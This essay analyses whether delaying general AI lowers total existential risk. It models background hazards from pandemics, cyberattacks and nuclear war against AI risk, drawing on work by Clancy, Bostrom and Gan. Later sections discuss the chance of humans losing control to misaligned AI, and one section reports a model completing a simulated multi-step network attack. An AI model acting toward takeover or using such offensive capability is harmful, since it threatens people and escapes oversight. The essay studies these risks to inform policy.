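In his essay for Works in Progress' *The Risks of Stagnation*, Aschenbrenner writes that poor people have to concentrate on making a living, while richer people begin to care about the environment and risks to life. Health spending is good evidence for this. It rose from about 5 percent of US output in 1950 to about 15 percent in 2000. *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (Robert Hall and Charles Jones, 2007) attributes most of the rise to the mechanism in these models, in which additional years of life become more valuable than additional goods as people consume more. Clancy adds that higher prices do not explain the whole trend, because people also appear to be consuming more health services.

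Someone who pays for medical care benefits personally and often soon. Existential safety protects everyone, including people who contribute nothing, and its success is hard to see because it consists of a disaster not happening. Societies can also learn from the deaths that ordinary dangers cause each year, for example by rebuilding roads that prove too dangerous, but no one would be left to correct a mistake that caused extinction.

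There is little direct evidence on existential safety. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, or roughly one dollar in every 700,000 of consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this a great underestimate of the relevant effort. It leaves out the consumption that people forgo because of regulation and the many measures against smaller disasters that also protect against larger ones. Even a thousand times Ord's figure would be only 0.14 percent of consumption, whereas Aschenbrenner's first simulation assumes that about 5 percent of workers already produce safety.

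The share spent on preventing humanity from destroying itself has at least risen. Three centuries ago, hardly anyone had conceived of the possibility, and nobody spent anything to prevent it. But the increase may owe more to the discovery of new dangers than to wealth. A society as rich as today's would have had no reason to pay for nuclear arms control in 1930.

The one large fall in a major human-made risk does not fit the wealth explanation well either. Nuclear risk declined around the end of the Cold War, when the Russian economy was shrinking, and it has probably risen since, although the nuclear powers are much richer. They are spending part of that wealth on new missiles. The clearest evidence that wealth makes people safer therefore comes from dangers they face in their own lives. Extending the same willingness to pay to dangers that no single country can remove would take a different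 kind of politics.

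## Whether defenses catch up during a delay

Rising wealth lowers risk only over centuries, so whether the world becomes safer during a ten-year delay of general AI depends on whether particular defenses improve. The results for a general slowdown do not show whether they will, because delaying general AI holds back only one technology.

### Slowing one technology and not the others

Recall the counterexample from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, in which the hazard is A × x. The danger A grows as (1 + t)^k, while protection makes x fall as (1 + t)^(−2). To get concrete figures, let t be in years and multiply the hazard by 0.01, so that it starts at 1 percent a year. (The scaling and the figures below are not from the paper.)

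If k = 0.5, the cumulative risk over the whole future is

0.01/(1 − 0.5) = 0.02,

and humanity has a 98 percent chance of surviving forever. If k = 1.5, the cumulative risk after t years is

0.02 × [√(1 + t) − 1].

This comes to 0.18 after a century and about 2 after ten thousand years. It grows without limit, so catastrophe is certain in the end. Protection improves at the same rate in both cases, and the hazard falls every year, so people in the second world would see steady progress and might wrongly conclude that they were safe.

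Now suppose that k = 0.5 and that A stays constant for ten years before growing again. The effect depends on how much of the progress in protection continues during those years.

| Speed of protection during the ten-year delay | Chance of eventual catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No delay | 2.0% |
| Normal speed | 1.4% |
| 75% of normal | 1.7% |
| 50% of normal | 2.3% |
| 25% of normal | 3.7% |
| Protection also stops | 11.3% |

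In this example, a delay breaks even if protection advances at about 62 percent of its normal speed. The delay therefore does harm if more than about 38 percent of the progress in protection depends on the delayed technology. The threshold would differ under another formula.

With k = 1.5, a single pause postpones catastrophe but cannot prevent it, because the danger outgrows protection again once the pause ends. Long-run survival would be possible only with a lasting change in how fast the danger grows relative to protection. It is also optimistic to assume that A stays constant during the pause, since existing models and cheaper laboratory methods would keep adding to the danger.

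### Choosing what comes first

Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002 that societies try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, according to the encyclopedia article *Differential technological development*. The article describes a policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, instead of changing the speed of all technology. Ord endorses this policy in *The Precipice*, partly because preventing a dangerous technology altogether may be too difficult.

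Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues adapted the idea for research funders and regulators. They distinguish three kinds of technology that can reduce the risk from a dangerous one. A safety technology, such as a lock on a DNA synthesizer, modifies the dangerous technology. A defensive technology, such as a vaccine, limits the harm without changing the source. A substitute, such as solar power in place of coal, provides similar benefits with less risk.

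Sandbrink and colleagues' main precedent is low-emission energy. The approach requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to influence when it arrives. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the peer-reviewed version, concludes only that both are "sometimes viable". Sandbrink and colleagues also think the approach can still help after a harmful technology has begun to spread. That would matter for pathogen methods that are already public, since nobody can delay their invention.

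The mathematician John von Neumann had rejected this kind of sorting decades earlier, in *Can we survive technology?* (1955). Clancy quotes his view that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". As evidence, von Neumann cited the attempt to keep military science secret, which in his experience worked for perhaps five years. He thought that only a complete end to technological progress would stop the dangerous parts, and that industrial civilization would never accept one. Lawsnap's *Can We Survive Technology* reproduces a passage in which he says that the more useful a technique was, the more destabilizing it could be. His remedy, quoted in *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, was a series of small, correct decisions from year to year.

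Clancy replies that five years could be very valuable if AI is about to transform society. The history of nuclear technology since 1955 also counts against von Neumann's argument. About thirty countries operate nuclear power reactors, but only nine have nuclear weapons. That separation has lasted much longer than five years, though it has depended more on controlling uranium and plutonium than on keeping knowledge secret. The chips needed to train advanced AI may be similarly easy to control, but published methods and downloaded models are not.

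Von Neumann's objection is stronger when a defense is developed from the dangerous technology itself. Vaccine researchers need to work with the pathogen, and a program that finds software flaws helps people both repair and exploit them. In these cases, slowing the dangerous technology also slows the defense, which moves us toward the lower rows of the table above.

Defenses can catch up during a delay only if they improve faster than the threats, people put them to use, and they do not depend on the AI being postponed. Invention can be quick, but von Neumann observed that human habits and reaction times limit the speed of most processes, however fast machines become.

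### Biological defenses

Several defenses against pandemics, including early detection, work on almost any pathogen, so defenders don't need to predict what an attacker will build. If infections double every three days, an outbreak found a month earlier is about a thousandth of the size. Existing methods can reveal an unfamiliar virus by sequencing the genetic material in wastewater, but this requires sampling in enough places and officials who are willing to act on an ambiguous signal.

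Vaccines can be invented long before they are ready to use. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, but regulators did not authorize it until December. Trials and manufacturing took most of that time. More capable AI might shorten the trials by choosing better candidates, but it could have saved at most a few days of design work.

Clean indoor air and respirators avoid this wait because people can install or stockpile them in advance. In a 2022 experiment, Eadie and colleagues used lamps that emit far-ultraviolet light, which kills microbes and appears to be much safer for skin and eyes than ordinary germicidal light. The lamps removed more than 90 percent of airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber, but few buildings have them today. Such equipment would have to be widespread to make an epidemic shrink on its own. If each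 infected person would otherwise infect three others, defenses must prevent more than two thirds of infections. Equipment that prevents 80 percent of transmission where it is installed would therefore have to cover more than 83 percent of the places where people would catch the disease. At half that coverage, each infected person would still infect two others.

Screening DNA orders could stop an attack before it starts, but it has large gaps. In 2023, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt tested it by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. AI has created another gap. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that their genetic sequences looked unfamiliar, and many of the redesigned versions passed the screening software. After developers updated the software, it caught on average 97 percent of the versions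 most likely to work. Defenders closed most of this gap within months and without general AI, though the update doesn't help when a supplier doesn't screen its orders.

Funding for defenses can also fall. In August 2025, the US health department began to wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Delaying general AI would not have prevented these cuts.

Some defenses against biological attacks thus do not depend on general AI, but people have not deployed them widely enough. If the number of people able to engineer a pandemic grows by 10 percent a year, as in the earlier example, defenses have to cut the success rate of attacks by 61 percent over ten years just to keep the hazard constant. Broad screening, clean air and stockpiled respirators could plausibly achieve that if people deploy them rather than only study them.

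### Software

In computer security, the same tool can help both attackers and defenders. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It withheld the model from the public and gave access to selected companies and maintainers of widely used software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had an equally capable model. When Anthropic announced this program, Project Glasswing, more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unrepaired.

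The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, tested the same model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the network, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-guarded one.

Staged access of this kind gives defenders a head start, but its value depends on how quickly people install patches. Suppose defenders find 80 percent of the flaws that a model can detect, and 60 percent of users install the patches before attackers get a similar model. Exposure then falls by 48 percent. It would fall by 60 percent if defenders found every flaw but users were no quicker, and by 72 percent if defenders still found only 80 percent but 90 percent of users installed the patches in time. The last users to install patches may be the most important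 ones, because hospitals and power companies often run old systems that they cannot easily update.

A pause in building stronger models could help defenders more in cybersecurity than in biology. A model of fixed ability can find only so many flaws in a given program, and once defenders have repaired them, it poses little further threat to that program. A stronger model may find flaws that earlier ones missed, leaving defenders with more to repair. But the advantage of a pause would disappear if some developers ignored it. Programmers also keep adding code with new flaws, and defenders have to deal with every flaw because attackers need only one that works.

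A cyberattack alone is unlikely to kill a large share of humanity. Cyberattacks matter to catastrophic risk mainly because they could disable essential services, interfere with nuclear warning systems or let someone steal a dangerous AI model.

### Nuclear weapons

No technical defense against a large nuclear attack is in sight. Von Neumann thought that nuclear weapons had advanced too quickly for defenses to plausibly keep up, and that even a minor invention could decide a war before the other side devised a countermeasure. A defense that stopped 90 percent of Russia's roughly 1,800 deployed strategic warheads would let about 180 through, enough to destroy most large American cities.

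An imperfect missile defense can also increase the danger. An opponent may build more missiles to overwhelm it, or fear that it is meant to stop the weakened retaliation that would follow a first strike. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses by treaty in 1972 for such reasons, and the United States withdrew from that treaty in 2002.

Protection against nuclear war is therefore mostly political. Governments could use a delay to negotiate limits, improve crisis communication or take missiles off high alert, and none of this requires general AI. But they could have done so at any time in the past ten years, and the risk probably rose over that period. A delay would give them more time but no new reason to agree. Its main benefit for nuclear risk may be to postpone any destabilizing effects of general AI, such as making hidden submarines easier to find.

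### Would faster science bring safety sooner?

In Clancy's economic model, scientific progress leads to a more dangerous biological era. Pausing all science for a year delays that era by a year, but people also lose a year's worth of gains in income and health.

His simplest version considers a parent who cares about one child and one grandchild. The child is born just as the danger begins, and d is the extra chance of dying in each dangerous year. One more such year costs d of the child's lifetime welfare and, because a child who dies never becomes a parent, another d of the grandchild's. Science takes a long time to pay off, so only the grandchild benefits, by a fraction x from higher income and y from longer life. Science is worth the danger if

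2d < x + y.

Clancy estimates x at 0.125 percent and y at 0.261 percent, so the break-even value of d is about 0.19 percent a year. His fuller models put the break-even value at roughly 0.13 to 0.15 percent. The forecasting tournament's figures imply lower added mortality than this, at 0.0385 percent a year for the experts and 0.0021 percent for the superforecasters. On either estimate, faster science would be worth its biological dangers if extinction were impossible.

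The possibility of extinction makes the answer much less clear. Clancy derives a yearly extinction risk of 0.02286 percent from the experts' forecasts, about 140 times the 0.00016 percent he derives from the superforecasters'. For a pause in science to be better, the future beyond the present era would have to be worth between 95 and 472 years of the whole world's present welfare on the experts' figures, depending on how he models health. On the superforecasters' figures, it would have to be worth between about 19,000 and 91,000 years. Many people would value the future between those two ranges, so their conclusion depends on which group they trust.

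Clancy thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. One of his reasons is that the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts were less worried. Among superforecasters, the fifth who did this best put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4 percent, and the fifth who did it worst put it at 7 percent. But someone can predict other people's forecasts well without knowing how dangerous viruses are. He also cites an earlier exercise in which experts' central estimates added up to 2.75 biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, when apparently only one occurred. That is weak evidence, since one attack or none would happen about a quarter of the time even if 2.75 were the true average.

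Clancy's best argument is that pessimism carries over between unrelated subjects. The third of tournament participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14 percent chance that asteroids, volcanoes or other natural events would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01 percent. AI can hardly explain that difference, so some people seem to give high estimates for disasters in general. Clancy thinks such people are more likely to become experts on catastrophe, which is plausible, but the tournament doesn't show how large the resulting bias is.

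### Racing to safety

In Clancy's main model, the dangerous biological era ends only when something like transformative AI ends the present era. He also considers that ordinary science might end the danger by developing defenses. In that case, faster science could shorten the dangerous era, for the reason given earlier about general acceleration.

To support this possibility, he points out that researchers respond to threats. US government funding for research on 107 categories of disease roughly follows the number of deaths they cause. The government's infectious disease institute received large budget increases in the 1980s because of AIDS and in the 2000s because of fears of bioterrorism. In 2020, researchers started even more clinical trials for COVID-19 than would be expected from its potential death toll, and about 5 percent of the scientific papers published after May were about the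 disease.

Most of these surges came after many people had died. The bioterrorism funding is the most encouraging example for a delay, because governments acted largely in anticipation of a disaster. Clancy notes that tournament participants thought an engineered pandemic that humanity survives was much more likely than one that causes extinction. The world might therefore get a warning first, but relying on that warning would mean accepting a very large disaster.

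Clancy also calculated how effective the defenses would have to be. A program that speeds up science by one year adds a year of exposure to the biological danger. To make up for this, it has to permanently cut the yearly extinction risk by about 2 percent. Clancy estimates that a typical year of science reduces ordinary mortality risk by 0.26 percent, so general scientific progress would have to be nearly eight times as effective against extinction as it is against ordinary causes of death. Targeted work on defenses might achieve that, which is a good argument for choosing which research to speed up.

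It may also be too late for a pause in science to help. If researchers have already published everything an attacker needs, stopping science postpones none of the danger and only sacrifices benefits. Clancy gives this a 50 percent chance. He gives another 50 percent chance to the possibility that faster science reduces existential risk. Combined with his 25 percent chance that the experts are right, this leaves

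0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6 percent

for a world in which faster science is not worth the extinction risk. He therefore recommends pursuing scientific progress and risk reduction as separate goals.

If the knowledge needed for a biological attack is already public and attackers are only waiting for AI that can help them use it, delaying that AI postpones the danger while biologists continue to build defenses. But if advances in biology are creating the danger and AI would supply the defenses, a delay leaves people exposed for longer. Clancy describes both cases. Evidence on existing models suggests a mix of the two, because AI already helps novices with the theory but has not yet clearly helped them in the laboratory.

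### How much narrow AI can do

Whether a delay helps depends partly on how much defensive work can continue without general AI. In biology, most of it probably can. Existing AI tools can help design vaccines and recognize disguised DNA sequences, and the physical defenses hardly need AI. General AI could do research faster and might invent new defenses. But in the next ten years, money, legislation and manufacturing are likely to limit pandemic protection more than a shortage of ideas will.

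In software, the boundary between narrow and general AI is harder to draw, because the models that find the most flaws are general-purpose and can also write essays and plan experiments. If a delay allowed developers to keep improving these models for security work, the improvements would also bring general AI closer. If it froze the models' abilities at the present level, defenders could still use the current models, and attackers would face the same limit if everyone observed it.

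The case for needing general AI is strongest for unforeseen dangers, because no one can install defenses against them in advance. General AI might be the only researcher capable enough to respond in time. Unforeseen dangers make up over a third of Ord's background risk, so this is a serious objection to a long delay. The objection is weaker against a delay of a few years, because a technology nobody has imagined yet would also take time to develop and spread.

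### Signs of a wasted delay

A government that supported a delay could check whether defenses were catching up. For biology, it could measure the share of DNA suppliers that refuse disguised orders, the share of essential workers with a good respirator, and the time from the first infections to detection in a realistic exercise. For software, it could measure how long critical systems remain exposed after a repair becomes available. Spending and publications are easier to count, but they can rise for years without making anyone safer.

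These measures need targets that reflect the growth of the threat. If the number of capable people grows 10 percent a year, the success rate of biological attacks should be 25 percent lower after three years to offset that growth. If tests then showed that 36 of 38 suppliers still shipped disguised orders, the delay would not have improved that layer of defense. A government would then need to use the delay differently, because another three years of the same policy would only let the threat grow further.

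## Weighing a delay's added exposure against the AI risk it removes

Stronger defenses make delaying general AI less dangerous, but the purpose of the delay is to make general AI itself safer. Waiting a year lowers the total risk only if that year's safety work removes more AI risk than the added exposure to other dangers creates.

### The condition for waiting another year

Suppose developers can introduce general AI now, with a probability p of existential catastrophe, or a year from now, with a lower probability q because researchers have had another year to make it safer. Let d be the probability that, during the year of delay, some danger that general AI would have removed destroys humanity. Dangers that general AI would not affect are the same either way, so they don't change the comparison.

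Humanity survives with probability 1 − p if there is no delay and (1 − d)(1 − q) if there is one. Waiting is therefore safer when

p − q > d(1 − q).

The left side is the AI risk that a year of safety work removes, and the right side is the added exposure. The added exposure is slightly smaller than d because a disaster during the wait makes no difference in cases where general AI would have caused one anyway.

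If p is 10 percent and q is 9 percent, a year's delay lowers AI risk by one percentage point. If the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year and general AI would end it completely, the delay adds 0.09 points, so waiting removes about eleven times as much risk as it adds. These risk levels are close to Ord's, but the yearly fall in AI risk is an assumption.

If general AI would leave the other dangers unchanged, d is zero, and any safety progress makes waiting safer. If general AI would make them worse, d is negative, and waiting lowers the risk even without safety progress.

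In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), Stephen McAleese concluded that delaying superintelligent AI tends to lower total existential risk if AI risk is high relative to all other existential risks, and to raise it if AI risk is relatively low. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the condition above depends on how fast AI risk falls. There would be no reason to wait for safety work if AI risk were 50 percent and no research could reduce it, but there would be a strong reason if the risk were 2 percent and researchers could halve it in a year.

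### How long to wait

Safety work removes less risk each year as less remains, so a delay should end when another year would add as much exposure as it removes. Let a be the cumulative AI risk if general AI arrives now, r the rate at which that risk falls, and b the constant background hazard that general AI would end. After T years the AI risk is ae^(−rT), and it is falling by rae^(−rT) a year. Setting that equal to b gives the best delay:

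T = (1/r) × ln(ra/b).

If ra is smaller than b, the best delay is zero. If the background hazard grows at a rate g, then r + g replaces r in the fraction, and b is the hazard at the start.

The table is an illustration based on invented assumptions, not a forecast. It assumes that AI risk falls at a continuous rate of 10 percent a year, and that general AI ends all background risk if it does not cause a catastrophe itself.

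| AI risk today | Background hazard | Best delay | Total risk with a 10-year delay | Total risk with the best delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% a year, constant | 24 years | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 0.1% a year, rising 5% a year | 16 years | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 0.1% a year, falling 5% a year | 47 years | 4.6% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 0.5% a year, constant | 7 to 8 years | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| 1% | 0.1% a year, constant | Under 3 weeks | 1.4% | 1.0% |

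Without a delay, the total risk would be 10 percent in the first four cases and 1 percent in the last. A rising background hazard shortens the best delay because each further year of waiting adds more risk than the one before, and a falling hazard lengthens it.

The exact length of the delay matters less than the table might suggest. In the first case, any delay between 15 and 35 years leaves total risk within half a percentage point of the minimum, and the first ten years remove more than three quarters of the risk that the full 24 would.

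The best delay depends on the ratio of AI risk to background hazard, so multiplying both by ten barely changes it. The best delay in the last row is close to zero only because that row combines a low AI risk with an unchanged background hazard. If the background hazard were also ten times lower, at 0.01 percent a year, the best delay would be about 23 years. People who are generally pessimistic about catastrophes may therefore agree with optimists about timing, though the optimists have less to gain from delaying.

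Over a two-year delay, the level of the background hazard matters far more than its trend. A hazard that starts at 0.1 percent a year adds 0.20 percent if it stays constant, 0.21 percent if it rises by 5 percent a year and 0.19 percent if it falls by 5 percent a year. A constant hazard of 0.5 percent a year adds 1 percent. The delay lowers AI risk from 10 to 8.3 percent. To cancel that benefit, the background hazard would have to be about 0.95 percent a year, roughly ten times the rate derived from Ord's estimates.

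The pace of safety progress is a more serious uncertainty. With an AI risk of 10 percent and a constant background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, waiting helps only if AI risk falls by more than about 1 percent of its current level each year. This threshold is low, but slow progress makes the benefit small. If AI risk fell by 2 percent a year, the best delay would be 37 years, and it would lower total risk only from 10 to 8.4 percent.

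Progress may also come in bursts, so looking only one year ahead can mislead. If the first year of research did not lower the risk but made it possible to halve it in the second, the one-year comparison would favor going ahead even though a two-year delay would be much safer.

### Counting ordinary deaths

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches very different conclusions because he asks when superintelligence should arrive to give people alive today the longest and best lives. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most deaths from disease and aging.

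His basic model gives everyone a yearly chance of dying of 1 in 40 before general AI and 1 in 1,400 afterward, which is about the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. If the only choice were between introducing AI immediately and never doing so, introducing it would raise a person's life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone was below 97 percent. If AI raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

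When waiting makes AI safer, the best delay in this model is

T = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the initial AI risk, r is again the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after general AI. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results, among others:

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
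|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

In this model, an initial risk of 10 percent that falls by 10 percent a year justifies no delay. If we replace ordinary mortality with a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year that general AI would end, the same formula gives a delay of about 22 years, close to the 24 in the illustration above. Nearly all of the disagreement therefore comes from whether ordinary deaths count against waiting.

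Bostrom expects other existential risks to grow, but his model has no separate term for them. It accounts for them mainly in a variant where the yearly chance of dying doubles to 1 in 20 once general AI is technically possible, for example because of new biological weapons or a major war. The doubling shortens the best delay only modestly. Adding a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year to the basic model would shorten its nonzero delays by about four months when AI risk falls by 10 percent a year.

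Assuming a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year overstates how many people would die during a short delay. The assumption gives the right average remaining life expectancy, but it spreads deaths evenly across ages, when most people alive today are young and will die decades from now. The model has 22 percent of them dying within ten years, while Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 0.8 percent of the population a year, or roughly 8 percent over a decade. If the initial AI risk is 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, using the lower death rate in the formula lengthens the justified delay from eight months to roughly ten years.

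Discounting future years by 3 percent annually lengthens the best delay from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after general AI is also twice as good as life today, the best delay falls to zero. Bostrom adds that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early arrival than young and comfortable people do.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that this analysis ignores future generations, whom many living people care about. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Finally, he faults Bostrom for not discussing consent, because he thinks developers should get a solid majority of the world's population to agree before they build superintelligence.

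Including future generations favors a longer delay, because it makes ordinary deaths small compared with the loss of humanity's future. But an engineered pandemic that ended humanity during the wait would also destroy that future, so the background hazard still counts. Häggström does not discuss that hazard. His point about consent concerns who has the right to decide, and it would hold even if the calculation were correct.

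Bostrom says his results are only part of the answer. He had planned a second analysis, of the timing that minimizes existential risk, but left it out to keep the paper shorter. In the discussion below the online version, he says he would not endorse an exclusive focus on existing people, though he thinks their interests may form part of a more plausible view. One reader replied that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a tenuous chance of immortality. That slightly overstates the case, because under the simplest version of the model a gamble with less than a 3 percent chance of success is not worth taking. But one with a 5 percent chance is, so the objection is still a good one.

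### A twelve-month pause

Gan's scenario covers only the 18 months between the full automation of software engineering and the arrival of AI that outperforms top experts. In it, a twelve-month pause at the start of that period cuts the chance that humans permanently lose control of AI from 75 to 40 percent.

Both percentages come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which offers them "for the sake of example" and describes its writers as highly uncertain about how hard alignment is. The 40 percent also applies to a different policy, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan assumes that this policy achieves as much as a twelve-month pause with no growth in the companies' computing power.

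He then works backward and finds that, for the pause to have that effect, each month of safety research must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Twelve months would then reduce the later cumulative risk from 1.386 to 0.493. Exposure to existing AI during the pause adds 0.018, which brings the total to 0.511, or a 40 percent chance.

The value of a month's pause follows the same logic as the condition for waiting a year:

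value = mA − w.

Here A is the AI hazard still ahead, m is the rate at which research reduces it, and w is the monthly hazard from the existing AI. At the start of the period, mA − w is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. If researchers learn at a steady rate, the value of pausing falls as development continues, because the existing AI becomes more dangerous and research has less remaining hazard to reduce. With the usual share of computing power going to safety, a pause that starts after about month 16 of the 18-month period does more harm than good.

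Gan's hazard covers only loss of control of AI. Adding a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year subtracts another 0.00008 from the value of each month and raises the 40 percent by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Other dangers would thus hardly affect the case for this pause, but only because the scenario assumes such a large AI risk and such fast safety research. A year of research removes nearly two thirds of the later AI hazard, compared with about a tenth in the earlier illustration.

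Others think the risk is much lower. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers, which found median estimates of 5 to 10 percent.

### How productive safety research must be

A pause at the start of Gan's scenario would reduce risk even if safety research achieved very little. If the risk without a pause stays at 75 percent, his formula gives the pause a positive value as long as research is at least 2 percent as productive as he assumes.

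Promising a particular level of safety within a limited time is much harder. Gan considers a government that wants to keep the total hazard from three leading companies below 0.0492 a month, about 1.6 percent per company, without delaying any stage of development by more than a year. Operating the final AI without any safety knowledge would carry a hazard 57 times that limit, so researchers would have to halve the hazard nearly six times to meet it.

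Even if companies devoted all their computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at the assumed productivity, and all of them together would take 17.2 months. The government has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. No policy can therefore keep both promises if safety research is less than 57 percent (17.2/30) as productive as assumed.

This is a minimum, because companies also need computing power to develop the AI. Gan shows that 69 percent is enough if companies spend the first twelve months only on safety and then follow the original development schedule a year late. Their computing power quadruples during that year, so the schedule then requires an eighth of it instead of half, and they can use the rest for safety. At 69 percent productivity, this plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. It is unknown whether any policy can succeed between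 57 and 69 percent.

Nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard, and the percentages are relative to a figure that Gan derived from the AI Futures Project's example. A government therefore cannot use them to determine whether a one-year pause would be enough. Evidence about the productivity of safety research would matter a great deal, because at half the assumed productivity, keeping the hazard below the limit would take a delay of 25 months instead of 12, and at a quarter it would take 52.

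### When a pause teaches researchers little

A delay can produce little safety progress if researchers lack good ideas or companies label ordinary development as safety work. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies reserve a share of their computing power, such as 25 percent, for safety research and publish nearly all of the resulting code and findings. A company that used this share to improve its products would then give its discoveries to competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of the safety research to avoid revealing them, which could make the research less relevant.

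Slowing down without learning anything is harmful in Gan's model. Among the policies he examines, one would limit the share of computing power that companies can use to make AI more capable, and another would require them to use older AI for research. Each would delay some stage of development by a year at the assumed productivity. If safety research achieves nothing, the first raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points and the second by 16.8.

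A complete twelve-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if researchers learned nothing. Computing power keeps growing during the pause in this version, so companies move quickly through the later, more dangerous stages when they resume. But this result assumes that rapid advances are no more dangerous than the same advances spread over a longer time. Many people fear that a sudden jump after a pause would leave no time to notice problems, in which case the pause could increase the risk.

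Researchers also disagree about when a pause would be most useful. Bostrom favors reaching general AI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before widespread use, because researchers could study the actual system and use it in safety work. The AI Futures Project also considers time more valuable late in development, when AI can contribute more to alignment. Gan, however, finds that the best time to pause is at the beginning if productivity is constant and knowledge stays useful.

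He also tests a case in which stronger AI triples the productivity of safety research and half of what researchers learn early becomes obsolete. The best time to start a twelve-month pause then moves to the ninth month, but the gain from waiting is modest, because the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 48 points instead of 45. A late pause also requires companies to stop when the commercial and military rewards of continuing are greatest, so this small advantage could easily disappear if waiting made a pause less likely.

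### Rivals who do not pause

The condition for waiting assumes that nobody else introduces general AI in the meantime. Suppose the leading developer can lower its AI risk from 10 to 9 percent by waiting a year, while a less careful rival would bring a risk of 15 percent. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the delay breaks even if the rival has a 15 percent chance of introducing general AI first. If the chance is higher, the delay increases the total risk. The background hazard hardly affects this result, so for a one-year pause the rival is the greater concern.

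Gan's model represents rivals only by a twelve-month limit on delay. That figure also comes from the AI Futures Project, which estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead but that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Such a limit treats the rival as harmless until the year is over and leaves out how the rival would react.

Rivals' progress may partly depend on the leader's. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to imitate and less advanced methods to steal. If so, the American lead would shrink more slowly during a pause than the two countries' own research would suggest. But the argument weakens the closer a rival comes to developing its own methods, and it does not apply to a rival that is already equally capable.

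Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead, because it needs no new enforcement and ends on its own when a competitor catches up. He says current leads are only a few months. A longer delay would require government action and probably an international agreement, and work might then move to secret programs or to the least cooperative countries. He also thinks the United States and China might agree to temporarily suspend large training runs if they were equally close to a dangerous system, with inspectors checking that the largest computing centers stood idle.

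Rivals may also accept more AI risk because each faces more danger than humanity as a whole. In the illustration with a constant background hazard, the delay should end when AI risk has fallen to b/r, which is 1 percent for humanity at a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year. A government that saw a 1 percent yearly chance of its own country's destruction, and expected general AI to end that threat, would accept an AI risk of 9.5 percent. It might then respond to better safety methods by introducing general AI sooner instead of more safely. Reducing tensions between such governments would lower the risk of war and make longer delays more acceptable to them.

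### Danger from existing AI

Existing AI stays in use during a delay, and its dangers count as added exposure if general AI would have ended them. If existing AI raises the annual hazard from a background level of 0.1 percent to 0.6 percent, the best delay in the illustration falls from 24 years to between five and six.

Gan's scenario implies an even greater danger, since the AI that exists at its start carries a hazard of 0.00235 a month, or about 2.8 percent a year. That is roughly thirty times the background hazard derived from Ord's estimates. A pause is still worthwhile there because safety research is so productive. If AI risk were 10 percent and fell by only 10 percent a year, a hazard that large would make any delay counterproductive, provided that general AI would end the hazard.

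That proviso is doubtful. General AI might help people find and stop dangerous older systems, but it could also make misuse easier. Governments have other ways to reduce the danger. Companies could withdraw a model that behaves dangerously, and safety research during the pause could make existing models safer to use, but neither measure would work for models people have already downloaded.

### If a delay makes war more likely

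In the calculations so far, waiting does not change the background hazard. Bostrom points out that an international pause could lead to conflict if countries accused each other of cheating, and that a campaign for one could intensify competition by drawing attention to AI's strategic importance. He gives no probability for either.

In the 2022 tournament forecasts, a nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity would lead to near-extinction about one time in 15 (experts) or one time in 54 (superforecasters). If a delay raised the chance of such a war by 5 percentage points, it would therefore add between 0.1 and 0.3 points of existential risk. In the first case of the illustration, a two-year delay lowers total existential risk by about 1.5 points. Even on the experts' figures, the chance of such a war would have to rise by more than 20 points to cancel that benefit.

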